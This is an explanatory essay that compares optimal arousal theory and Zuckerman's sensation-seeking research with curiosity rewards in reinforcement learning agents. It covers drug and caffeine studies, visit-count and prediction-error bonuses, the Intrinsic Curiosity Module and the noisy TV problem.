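# Optimal arousal theory and curiosity rewards: do novelty-seeking reinforcement learning agents behave like human sensation seekers?

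## Arousal, sensation seeking and curiosity rewards: the ideas being compared

In psychology, optimal arousal theory is the view that people and other animals act to keep their arousal near a preferred middle level. Arousal here means how active the nervous system is overall, from drowsiness to agitation. People look for stimulation when they are below their preferred level and for quiet when they are above it. The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman used this idea to explain sensation seeking, the personality trait of pursuing new and intense experiences and accepting risks to get them.

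A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have built agents that receive extra reward, usually called a curiosity reward, for encountering something new or something they predicted badly. These agents seek out unfamiliar places much as human sensation seekers do. It is harder to tell whether the causes are at all similar, and comparing them requires some terms from both fields.

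### Arousal and the inverted U

Sabat, de Dampierre and Tallon-Baudry (2025) point out in *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses* that textbook authors disagree on whether arousal is a single global state. Some reject the idea because pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance sometimes correlate only weakly with one another, or with how aroused people report feeling. The three researchers sorted 49,525 articles on arousal into seven clusters, including cognition, emotion, sex and sleep, and then pooled 221 brain-imaging studies. Four or five of the seven kinds of arousal converged on the anterior insula, a region folded into the side of the brain. This gives some support to the idea of a general level of arousal, though heart rate alone measures only part of it.

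The inverted-U curve goes back to Wilhelm Wundt, who proposed in the 1870s that the pleasure of many kinds of stimulation rises with intensity, peaks at a medium level, then falls until the stimulation becomes unpleasant. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) traces how the psychologist D. E. Berlyne extended the idea from intensity to "arousal potential", a stimulus's power to arouse through its novelty, uncertainty, complexity or the conflicting responses it provokes. Too little arousal potential causes boredom, too much causes anxiety, and curiosity arises in between. Wu interprets the two ends of the curve as separate rules, avoiding boredom and avoiding anxiety. This separation is useful because a machine can follow one rule and ignore the other.

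The Yerkes–Dodson law describes a second inverted U, easily confused with Wundt's, in which people and animals perform tasks best at intermediate arousal. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, drew such a curve, with the effectiveness of behaviour, not pleasure, on the vertical axis. He compared arousal to an engine without a steering gear because it energises behaviour but does not direct it. He also concluded that an animal at low arousal tends to repeat whatever raises its arousal, while at high arousal it finds a drop rewarding. That would explain why mild danger and hard puzzles attract people up to a point and repel them beyond it.

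Hebb's best evidence for the low end of the arousal range came from an experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott, who paid Canadian college students 20 dollars a day to do nothing, see nothing, and hear or touch very little. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then grew steadily unhappier. Some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report. One student, who badly needed money, quit for a hard-labour job paying 7 or 8 dollars a day, giving up more than half the pay to escape the monotony.

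The evidence for Berlyne's pleasure curve is mixed. In an experiment in *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 short excerpts of music. With familiarity held constant, ratings of beauty followed Berlyne's inverted U as complexity increased, but the other two measures of enjoyment did not. Pleasantness fell with complexity (a correlation of −0.26), and liking rose with it (0.29).

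The peak may also move with experience. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1957 study by Dember, Earl and Paradise, who put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, the horizontal stripes look nearly constant while the vertical ones keep changing. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and rats that began in the busier loop rarely switched. Dember and Earl concluded that an animal likes stimuli slightly more complex than those it is used to, so its preferred level of complexity rises with experience. This differs from a theory with a fixed set point, like the body's set point for temperature, where deviations in either direction are bad. Both are called optimal level theory, but an agent could fit one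 without fitting the other.

### Sensation seeking and its questionnaire

*A Review of Sensation Seeking and Its Empirical Correlates* (Maples-Keller, Berke and colleagues, 2016) starts from Zuckerman's 1979 definition of sensation seeking, which includes both a need for "varied, novel, and complex sensations and experiences" and a willingness to take physical and social risks for their sake. Needing novelty is different from being willing to take risks for it, and much of the difficulty in comparing people with agents comes from combining the two in one trait.

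Zuckerman's early explanation was that high sensation seekers may be chronically underaroused and need extra stimulation to reach their optimum. Bay Path University's *Zuckerman*, a textbook chapter, instead attributes the difference to the optimum itself, which is high for some people and low for others. Both explanations predict that high sensation seekers will pursue activities such as skydiving, but they differ on how aroused these people are at rest. Evidence about drugs later led Zuckerman to revise the arousal explanation, but not to abandon the trait. In his 1979 text, he also wrote that the high sensation seeker chooses stimuli that "maximize" internal sensations, which is different from holding them near a middle value.

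Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale (SSS) is a questionnaire with 40 items in its standard form, divided into four subscales. Each item offers two statements, and respondents score a point for picking the sensation-seeking one. The examples below come from *Polygenic Risk Profiles and the Manifestations of Alcohol Use Disorder*, a study that used the scale.

| Subscale | What it covers | A choice that scores a point |
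|---|---|---|
| Thrill and adventure seeking | Sports and physical activities with unusual sensations | Sometimes liking to do slightly frightening things, over avoiding dangerous activities |
| Experience seeking | New experiences through the mind and senses, as in music, travel or an unconventional life | Exploring a strange city alone and perhaps getting lost, over taking a guide |
| Disinhibition | Excitement through other people, in parties, sex and alcohol | Wild parties, over quiet ones with good conversation |
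| Boredom susceptibility | Dislike of sameness and routine, restlessness when little changes | Getting restless at home, over enjoying familiar surroundings |

The subscales are only loosely related. Maples-Keller and colleagues report correlations between them of .21 to .62, so a keen mountaineer may have no interest in parties, and a single setting in a computer program is unlikely to reproduce all four. The name of the third subscale, Disinhibition, is also misleading. Disinhibition generally means weak restraint of action in the face of risk, punishment or social rules, but a person can love wild parties and still have good self-restraint.

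### How a reinforcement learning agent works

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, a program called the agent moves a token along a corridor. A pile worth 5 points is one step to the left of the starting square, and a pile worth 10 is three steps to the right. Collecting either pile ends the round and returns the token to the start. The token's square is the state, and a move left or right is an action. The points are the reward, which is zero on most steps. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent starts with no information about where the piles are, tries different moves, and revises its policy towards whatever collects the most reward over time.

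"Over time" needs a definition, and the usual one gives later rewards less weight. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out, the agent maximises its expected discounted return, where the return from a given moment is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the 10 points, which arrive on the third step, count for 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. That is more than 5, so the best policy is to go right. If γ is 0.5, they count for only 2.5, and the best policy is to go left. Changing γ alone turns a patient policy into a hasty one in the same corridor, which is why it is tempting to use parameters like γ as stand-ins for temperament.

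Now move the large pile 300 steps away. A token moving at random would reach it about once in 300 rounds, and by then the agent would long since have settled for the 5 points. Curiosity rewards are meant for this sort of problem. Reward that the task or environment supplies, like the points, is extrinsic. Reward that the agent computes from its own experience is intrinsic. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way of combining them:

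$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

The superscripts mark the extrinsic and intrinsic parts, and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent version with weights λ and 1 − λ, since only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best. An agent with more curiosity can therefore be identical to one with less interest in points.

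Most formulas for the intrinsic reward use one of three quantities. Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a state before, surprise is how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted, and information gain is how much the observation changes the agent's model of the world. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) treats novelty and surprise as complementary. A familiar slot machine, for example, can still give a surprising result on every pull. Berlyne's notion of novelty was broader than most of these. According to Wu, it depended on how often an animal had met a stimulus, how recently, and how closely the stimulus resembled others, whereas a simple count of visits measures only how often.

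### Two meanings of "intrinsic motivation"

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when someone does it for its own sake. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one who does it because it is interesting and one who wants a good grade. Barto mentions Harlow's monkeys, which worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no food on offer. In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic motivation" refers to a number that the agent computes and maximises like any other reward.

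Under a strict definition of intrinsic motivation, a curious agent looks more like a student working for grades, except that it computes its own reward. Barto, Singh and Chentanez argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that an animal's reward signals also arise inside its head, even when the trigger is a pat or a word of praise, so in that sense all reward is intrinsic. Barto later proposed a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward instead of a sharp line. Rewards such as eating, which bear directly on survival and reproduction, are at one end, and play and exploration, whose benefits are distant and uncertain, are at the other.

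That seems right about where reward signals come from, but it does not address feeling, and Barto grants that standard RL has no reference to pleasantness or unpleasantness. Words such as "aversive" can therefore only describe an agent's behaviour. Something is aversive to an agent if the agent will give up reward to get away from it.

### Five tests

Barto also contrasts looking for a particular website, which ends when you find it, with looking for the best wine, which in principle never ends because the next bottle might be better. Optimal arousal theory describes the first kind of process and RL the second. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a designer can reward an agent according to how close it stays to a set point, and maximising that reward keeps the agent near that point. The comparison therefore depends on the reward function, and five questions can be asked about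 any particular one.

1. Is there a preferred level? The reward has to peak at some middle amount of novelty or surprise. An agent for which more is always better fails.

2. Is too much stimulation aversive? A smaller bonus for extreme novelty is not enough, since a reward of zero merely fails to attract. The agent has to retreat, and to pay for the retreat if necessary.

3. Is too little stimulation aversive, and does the need grow with time? Hebb's student gave up at least 12 dollars a day to escape monotony, and the distress set in only after some hours. An agent would need an internal state that changes while nothing happens, as hunger does. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats trained hungry to run for food ran slower as soon as they were tested well fed, before they could have learned that the food was now worth less to them.

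4. Are there stable individual differences that correspond to a parameter? The candidates include β, γ and the position of a set point. To count, one setting would have to predict an individual's choices across many tasks, as a trait is supposed to. Human sensation seeking is moderately heritable (.48 to .63 for the SSS subscales in one Dutch twin sample, according to Maples-Keller and colleagues). But it also rises between the ages of 10 and 15 and declines afterwards, so a constant would not do for a whole life.

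5. Is restraint weakened? Suppose a square carries a penalty of 3 points and a novelty bonus of 4. A curious agent will enter it. Yet the agent has counted the penalty in full and come out ahead, which is a strong appetite with nothing wrong with the brakes.

The fifth test shows why matching behaviour does not establish a matching mechanism. Yu and colleagues note that, for methods that infer rewards from observed behaviour, several different reward functions can explain the same actions. In the short corridor, an agent with γ = 0.5 and no curiosity goes left for the 5 points because it discounts the future steeply. A second agent has γ = 0.9 and a novelty bonus of 4 points on the left-hand square. The right-hand side is already familiar, so it has no bonus, and this agent also goes left because 5 + 4 is more than 8.1. In human terms, the first resembles an impulsive person and the second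 a sensation seeker. A single choice could not distinguish them, but repeated choices could. The novelty bonus shrinks as the left-hand square grows familiar, and once it drops below 3.1 points the second agent goes right, while the first keeps taking the 5 points indefinitely.

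## Zuckerman's theory of sensation seeking and how he revised it

Zuckerman's interest in sensation seeking grew out of his work on sensory deprivation. According to Bay Path University, the Canadian government began researching isolation under Hebb's direction after Chinese forces used "brainwashing" techniques in the Korean War, and Zuckerman then began his own experiments. He put volunteers in dark, soundproof rooms and restricted their touch and movement. The reactions he studied included anxiety, panic, hallucinations, boredom and complaints of not thinking clearly (Aluja, 2019, *In memoriam of Marvin Zuckerman*).

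Zuckerman wanted to predict who would react badly to sensory deprivation. Some psychologists called deprivation a "walk-in inkblot", because a person's character might shape their response to an empty room as it shapes what they see in an inkblot. Zuckerman first tried tests of anxiety and psychopathology, but Bay Path University reports that in his 1962 study none of the effects of deprivation seemed to correlate with any personality variable. Almost none of the questionnaires then in use measured how much stimulation a person likes. If people differ in this, the stimulation in a dark room falls further below the preferred level for some than for others, and the people with the larger gap should suffer more. Zuckerman and three colleagues published the first version of the Sensation Seeking Scale (SSS) in 1964 to measure the difference. According to Bay Path University, he later turned to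 the trait itself because he had trouble finding money for deprivation research.

The SSS records what people say they enjoy and doesn't measure arousal. It can therefore predict who takes up skydiving even though Zuckerman's explanation of the trait turned out to be more or less wrong.

### How the theory works, and its two versions

In Zuckerman's original theory, each person has their own preferred level of arousal and acts to stay near it. He at first placed this motive in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Psychologists believed that the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that controls wakefulness, regulated arousal.

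Let *b* be a person's resting arousal, *s* the arousal that stimulation adds, and *p* the preferred level. Discomfort grows with the distance between *b* + *s* and *p*, so the person looks for an amount of stimulation equal to

$$s = p - b$$

A high sensation seeker has a large *p* − *b*, either because *b* is low (chronic underarousal) or because *p* is high (a high optimum). Revelle, Humphreys and colleagues (1980), in *The Interactive Effect of Personality, Time of Day, and Caffeine*, noted that resting and ideal arousal levels may be independent, so stimulation seekers could have a low resting level, a high ideal level or both. They criticized arousal theory for not working out the consequences of each separately.

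Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a stimulant drug adds 10 units of arousal and a sedative removes 10.

| Person | Resting level | Preferred level | Distance from preferred level, no drug | After the stimulant | After the sedative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seeker, underaroused | 30 | 50 | 20 below | 10 below | 30 below |
| High seeker, high optimum | 50 | 70 | 20 below | 10 below | 30 below |
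| Low seeker | 50 | 40 | 10 above | 20 above | 0 |

Both high seekers need 20 units of stimulation and would make the same choices, so a researcher has to measure their bodily arousal to tell them apart. The underaroused one should have low arousal at rest and normal arousal when content, while the one with the high optimum should have normal arousal at rest and unusually high arousal when content.

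There is some evidence for underarousal. Maples-Keller and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which a low resting heart rate predicted later sensation-seeking scores. But arousal is hard to compare between people. Revelle and colleagues point out that a person is more aroused when their heart beats 80 times a minute than when it beats 60 times, but someone at 80 is not necessarily more aroused than someone else at 60. Other findings fit both versions equally well. In a 2008 study that Maples-Keller and colleagues describe, high scorers reported feeling sadder and less happy than low scorers while listening to peaceful music. A large gap between *p* and *b* would produce this result, whichever of the two is responsible.

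The theory also needs a way to determine which activities are arousing, independently of who chooses them. Mountain climbing, for example, might be exciting because it is dangerous or relaxing because climbers set their own pace. Revelle and colleagues thought arousal theory could not predict people's preferences until such questions were settled.

### The drug test of 1982

Drugs shift arousal, so researchers can use them to test the theory without having to classify hobbies. The earliest tests of the theory were weak and gave no clear answer. One compared the skin's electrical response to various designs with how much people liked them. Others looked at whether high sensation seekers among drug users preferred stimulants to depressants.

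*A Test of the Optimal Level of Arousal Theory of Sensation Seeking* (Carrol, Zuckerman and Vogel, 1982) studied 32 male medical students who had scored in the top or bottom tenth on the Sensation Seeking Scale (SSS). Each student took a placebo, a stimulant and a depressant in separate sessions. The theory predicted that high seekers would feel and perform better on the stimulant, and low seekers on the depressant. The two groups' responses generally did not differ.

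The result counts against both versions of the theory, because the drug columns in the table above are the same whether high seekers have a higher optimum or a lower resting level. If low seekers rest at their preferred level and not above it, a sedative would not help them, but the stimulant should still have moved high seekers towards their optimum and low seekers away from it.

With only 32 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. But their design was sensitive, because they picked people from the extremes of the scale and compared each person's results across three conditions. If the theory were the main explanation of the trait, the effect should have been large enough to find.

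Before the experiment was published, Zuckerman already thought that an optimal level of arousal could not adequately explain the findings he had collected. He titled his 1979 book *Sensation Seeking Beyond the Optimal Level of Arousal* and called its last chapter "A New Theory of Sensation Seeking" (Zuckerman, 1979).

### Later studies of stimulants and sedatives

Later drug studies have not found the crossover either, though some have found other differences between high and low sensation seekers. *Personality and the Subjective Effects of Acute Amphetamine in Healthy Volunteers* (White, Lott and de Wit, 2006) tabulates four earlier studies that gave amphetamine to 24 to 36 people each and scored them on the SSS. Hutchison and colleagues (1999) found that people who scored higher on experience seeking, disinhibition and boredom susceptibility felt more stimulated by the drug, with correlations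 of .42 to .49. The other three studies reported no such link.

White and colleagues suspected that sensation seeking was itself part of the problem, because it may combine a strong response to rewards, a lack of physical fear and a tendency to act on impulse. They gave 128 healthy volunteers a placebo, a 10 mg dose of d-amphetamine and a 20 mg dose on different days, measured the three tendencies with separate scales, and compared the top and bottom thirds on each. Fearless people felt a greater pleasant, energetic lift from the 10 mg dose. People high in social potency, the scale used as a measure of reward sensitivity, felt a marginally greater lift at 20 mg. Impulsivity made no difference to the positive effects at either dose.

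A gap between actual and preferred arousal does not obviously explain why people who do not mind physical danger would enjoy amphetamine more. The study did not use the SSS, so it cannot show which of the three tendencies drives SSS scores, but it suggests that someone can be impulsive without getting extra pleasure from a stimulant.

Sedatives test the original theory more sharply, because it predicts that high seekers will dislike them. In *Performance and Subjective Effects of Diazepam and D-Amphetamine*, Kelly, Delzer and colleagues (2009) recruited 18- to 21-year-olds who had scored consistently in the top or bottom third of their school year on a version of the SSS, taken annually between the ages of 10 and 14. Over 16 test days, they took placebo and three doses each of d-amphetamine and the sedative diazepam (Valium). High seekers reported more positive effects and low seekers reported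 more negative ones. The drugs also changed heart and blood-pressure readings and task performance more in high seekers than in low seekers.

The groups differed in this experiment, unlike in 1982, but the difference does not fit the theory, because a person below their preferred level of arousal should not welcome a drug that lowers it further. It seems more likely that high sensation seekers respond more strongly to the rewarding effects of drugs in general, whether those drugs excite or calm.

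In *Recreational Activities and d-Amphetamine Effects in High and Low Sensation Seekers*, Kelly, Klebaur and colleagues (2021) gave eight high and eight low sensation seekers d-amphetamine or a placebo, then had them watch films, play video games, read and listen to music. The material was all exciting on some days and all dull on others, based on ratings that 198 students had given beforehand. The drug had larger effects on high sensation seekers, and exciting material made people feel stimulated even without it. The researchers suggested that exciting experiences and amphetamine may act on the same dopamine reward pathway.

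The study had only 16 participants, so its results are only suggestive. The researchers also selected people with a scale that mixes sensation seeking with impulsivity. On the SSS, the resulting groups differed most in disinhibition (averages of 6.5 and 2.5), followed by boredom susceptibility (5.0 and 2.9), but did not differ significantly in thrill seeking or experience seeking. The larger drug effects may therefore occur in people who like wild parties and dislike routine, but not necessarily in thrill seekers such as mountaineers.

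### Caffeine in the morning and the evening

"Chronically underaroused" implies being underaroused most of the time. Revelle and colleagues tested a similar claim about extraversion rather than sensation seeking. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had proposed that extraverts have lower resting arousal than introverts. If people work best at a medium level of arousal, caffeine should help the underaroused and hinder those already at that level.

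In one of their experiments, 157 students had a drink with or without 200 mg of caffeine, then had 10 minutes to answer 60 questions from a practice test of verbal ability. Some took it at 9 a.m. and others at 7 p.m. The table shows the average number of correct answers on the first day, grouped by students' scores on the impulsivity items of Eysenck's questionnaire.

| Group | Morning, placebo | Morning, caffeine | Evening, placebo | Evening, caffeine |
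|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impulsivity | 24.05 | 20.10 | 19.00 | 22.23 |
| High impulsivity | 18.79 | 23.28 | 22.12 | 21.83 |

The morning results seem to support Eysenck. Caffeine lowered the less impulsive students' scores by about four answers and raised the more impulsive students' scores by more than four. In the evening, caffeine helped the less impulsive students and made almost no difference to the others. Across the experiments, first-day results mostly followed this pattern, though caffeine slightly lowered impulsive people's scores in the evening. Revelle and colleagues concluded that the two groups differ in the timing of their daily rhythm rather than in their permanent level of arousal, and that less impulsive people reach their peak arousal earlier in the day.

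On the evening of the second day, the pattern of who gained and who lost reversed again. The researchers could fit this to an arousal model only by adding assumptions, for example that impulsive students had got used to the experiment and no longer found it exciting. Results are easy to fit to an inverted U in this way, because unless researchers measure arousal separately, they can attribute any improvement to a person starting below the peak and any decline to starting at or above it.

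The experiments also measured performance, not enjoyment, and did not use the SSS. The impulsivity scale overlaps with sensation seeking, with items about longing for excitement and doing almost anything for a dare, but it also covers acting without thinking, and its reliability was poor (median .48). Even so, the morning results alone would have looked like evidence of a fixed difference in arousal. Testing whether high sensation seekers are chronically underaroused therefore requires measuring them at more than one time of day.

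### The catecholamine model of 1984

According to Kastrin (2023), in *Psychometric Properties of the Slovenian Version of Brief Sensation Seeking Scale*, Zuckerman revised his theory by replacing optimal arousal with an optimal level of catecholamine activity in the limbic system. Catecholamines are a family of chemical messengers that includes dopamine and noradrenaline, and the limbic system is a group of deep brain structures involved in emotion. Zuckerman had originally looked for the source of sensation seeking in the cortex.

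Zuckerman (1984), in *Sensation seeking*, describes the model as a loop. Stimulation and activity change catecholamine activity, which in turn affects mood and behaviour. At the optimal level, mood is good and the person or animal is active and sociable in useful ways. When catecholamine activity is very low or very high, mood is bad, movement becomes restricted or repetitive, and the individual becomes unsociable or aggressively antisocial. Other chemical messengers oppose these effects or keep the system stable.

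In this model, Zuckerman also suggested that novelty may be rewarding in itself when there is no threat, because it activates the brain cells that release noradrenaline. In the earlier arousal theory, people like something new because it brings them closer to their preferred level of arousal, so once they reach that level they have no reason to want more. Under the new model, someone who is already comfortable could still enjoy walking down a new street in daylight, though perhaps not at night with footsteps behind them.

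Zuckerman drew on biological evidence from people and animals. Strains of rodents differ markedly in how they behave in an open, unfamiliar space, and these differences may reflect brain chemistry. In people, Aluja describes a 1977 finding, supported by later studies, that high sensation seekers tend to have lower levels of monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down chemical messengers in the brain. More recently, *Dopamine Regulates Approach-Avoidance in Human Sensation-Seeking* (Norbury, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) used a dopamine-blocking drug to study people's choices about mild electric stimulation.

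Research since 1984 partly supports the model. Dopamine seems to be related to sensation seeking, but Maples-Keller and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which healthy men with low or high scores had lower dopamine availability than those in the middle. If a shortage of dopamine made people seek sensations, the low scorers should seek them too. The genetic evidence is also modest. In one 2002 study, four dopamine receptor genes accounted for 5.25 per cent of the variation in novelty seeking, a closely related trait.

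The drug experiments are a problem for the new model too. Amphetamine acts directly on catecholamine systems, so if high and low seekers normally sit at different points on Zuckerman's new curve, the same dose should improve the mood of some and push others past the peak. That is much the same crossover that failed to appear in 1982. The stabilising messengers might hide the effect, but then the model becomes harder to test. Zuckerman's revision rests on better biology than the theory it replaced, but it doesn't explain much better why stimulants failed to divide the groups.

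### A recent defence of optimal arousal

Some psychologists think the field gave up on arousal theory too early. Gustafsson, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Burdett (2024) defend an updated version of it in *A shared "optimal-level of arousal"*, a short commentary on another group's model of novelty seeking. They object to treating novelty as a basic need, because too much of it is overwhelming. They think people need the right total amount of stimulation, and that novelty is one way of getting it.

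Total stimulation depends on the setting as well as on what a person is looking at. A familiar room provides little stimulation, so a person there should explore something new. In an unfamiliar room, the same person may already be near the optimum and should prefer something familiar. A tourist who orders a familiar dish for dinner after a day in a foreign city would be behaving as the model predicts.

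Mood also affects novelty seeking, for a related reason. Gustafsson and colleagues cite studies in which people and animals were more drawn to novelty when they were happy or in comforting company, and more drawn to the familiar when under physical stress. They propose that a person who feels secure uses broader mental categories, so a new object seems more like things they already know and is less arousing. They explain in a similar way why newborns prefer what is familiar, while older infants, who have more experience and mental resources, prefer what is new and complex.

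A bored person can also create their own stimulation by fidgeting, daydreaming or making something. The commentary links low arousal to broad, undirected curiosity and a wide search for ideas, and high arousal to narrower thinking that solves a particular problem and simplifies a situation.

This theory explains how one person's interests shift during a day better than the original did. It explains why the same person might want an adventure on Saturday and an old film on Sunday, and its claim about familiar and unfamiliar rooms is easy to test. However, the commentary contains no new data and does not address the drug experiments. It also does not show that people who score high on the SSS have a different optimum from everyone else, which was the part of Zuckerman's theory that failed. If mood, setting, age and mental resources can all change how arousing an object is, a researcher can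 explain almost any choice afterwards, so the model is of little use unless it specifies those quantities before the choice.

### Which version an agent would have to match

Recent papers still use both forms of the older theory. *Sensation Seeking's Differential Role in Face-to-Face and Cyberbullying* (2019) attributes sensation seeking to chronically low arousal that people find unpleasant. *Neurodevelopmental Model Explaining Associations between Sex Hormones, Personality, and Eating Pathology* (2023) describes sensation seekers as people who need more stimulation than others to maintain their optimal level. Neither description matches Zuckerman's 1984 model, so a claim that curious RL agents resemble sensation seekers could mean several things.

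For a simple agent, underarousal and a high optimum are equivalent. Suppose the agent's reward at every step is −(*b* + *s* − *p*)², which is highest when arousal equals the preferred level. Lowering the resting level *b* by 20 changes every reward exactly as raising the preferred level *p* by 20 does, so the agent will choose the same actions. In people, researchers can at least in principle tell the two apart by measuring the body at rest. It would make sense to call an agent underaroused only if its resting level also did something else, such as slowing its movements.

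The 1984 model is harder to copy in full because mood, activity and sociability all depend on the same internal level. But its claim that novelty is rewarding when there is no threat is closer to an ordinary curiosity bonus than anything in the arousal theory is, provided that danger can cancel the bonus. An agent built to hold its arousal at a set point instead copies the version of the theory that Zuckerman gave up, although that version is the best known.

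## How curiosity rewards are computed and what they make an agent seek

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) defines extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. For example, an item worth ten points in a game is worth ten points the first time the agent collects it and the thousandth. A curiosity reward does depend on past experience, so a room that earns the agent a high reward today may earn it nothing next week. There are four main ways to compute a curiosity reward, and they differ most when part of the environment is random.

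Two imaginary places show the differences. One is a room the agent has never entered, where nothing ever changes. The other has a screen that shows +1 or −1 at random, each half the time. The agent can learn everything about the room, but all it can learn about the screen is that the two numbers are equally likely.

### Counting visits

The simplest method keeps a table with one entry for each state, adds 1 to the entry at each visit, and pays a bonus of

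$$r^i = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the room pays 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The screen pays the same amounts if the table treats standing in front of it as a single state.

A bonus of 1/N would fall faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks this quickly can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. A bonus of 1/√N shrinks at the same rate as the typical error in an average of N noisy observations, so it roughly tracks how wrong the agent could still be about a place. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this bonus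 balances exploring and collecting reward nearly optimally when the states are few enough to list, even in highly random worlds.

A table of counts stops working when the agent sees through a camera. A slight change in the light produces a new image, so nearly every image has a count of 1 and gives the full bonus. If the screen showed a new pattern of static each time the agent looked, the bonus would stay at 1.

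The 2016 paper dealt with this by replacing the table with a density model, a program that estimates how probable an image is, given the images it has already trained on. The program notes the probability ρ of the current image, trains on that image once more, and notes the new probability ρ′. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives a formula equivalent to

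$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{1}{\rho'/\rho - 1}$$

for the "pseudo-count", which then takes the place of N in the bonus. If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is 5 and the bonus is 0.45. If it doubles to 0.020, the pseudo-count is 1 and the agent gets the full bonus. An image that the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it looks like familiar ones.

### Prediction error and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

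Another way to compute a curiosity reward is to use the agent's prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber describes a version he built in 1990, in which one neural network predicted sensory inputs and another chose actions, partly to maximise the first network's errors.

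Suppose the room is described by a single number, 1, and the model starts by guessing 0. After each visit, it guesses the average of what it has seen, counting the initial 0 as one observation. Its squared error is 1 on the first visit, 0.25 on the second, 0.06 on the fourth and 0.0001 on the hundredth. The screen shows +1 or -1 at random with equal probability, so the best guess is 0 and the squared error stays at 1. Always guessing +1 would give an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average.

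Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so an agent that predicts pixels stays curious about the leaves indefinitely, although they make no difference to it. Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, predicts a summary of the image instead. It works in four steps:

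1. An encoder, φ, turns each image into a list of 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model takes the lists from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model takes the earlier list and the action, and predicts the later list.
4. The forward model's error becomes the reward:

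$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. The leaves' positions do not help identify which button the agent pressed, so the encoder is not trained to record them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze based on the game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, agents without curiosity never learned to reach it, while those with the module always did. From 350 steps away, agents with the module reached it in 66 per cent of runs, while those using a version that predicted pixels never did. When white noise covered 40 per cent of the image, agents with the module still got a perfect score on the 270-step task, while the pixel-predicting agents did much worse. Agents given random numbers as the curiosity reward never reached the vest, so the benefit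 did not come simply from making the agent more active.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It got stuck before a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. Without further training, the agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. Extra curiosity training on that level reduced the distance to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy degraded. Pathak and colleagues call this "vaguely analogous to boredom".

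### The noisy TV problem

The white noise in the Doom test changed regardless of what the agent did. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a harder case, in which the agent controlled the source of randomness. The test used another nine-room maze, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

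The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two ways of summarising the image, an inverse model like Pathak's and a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning with both. An inverse model is little help here because a change of channel helps it identify which action the agent took, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen.

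This is the noisy TV problem, the attraction of some curious agents to randomness from which they can learn nothing. Some agents did come to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough, so the television was easier to resist than a common thought experiment had suggested. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in ordinary games and built the maze to demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur elsewhere.

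*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar trap, in which surprise-driven agents developed a habit of firing in a 3D maze. The paper's method rewards observations many steps away from anything in the agent's memory. The view after firing is only one step from the view before, so firing earns no reward.

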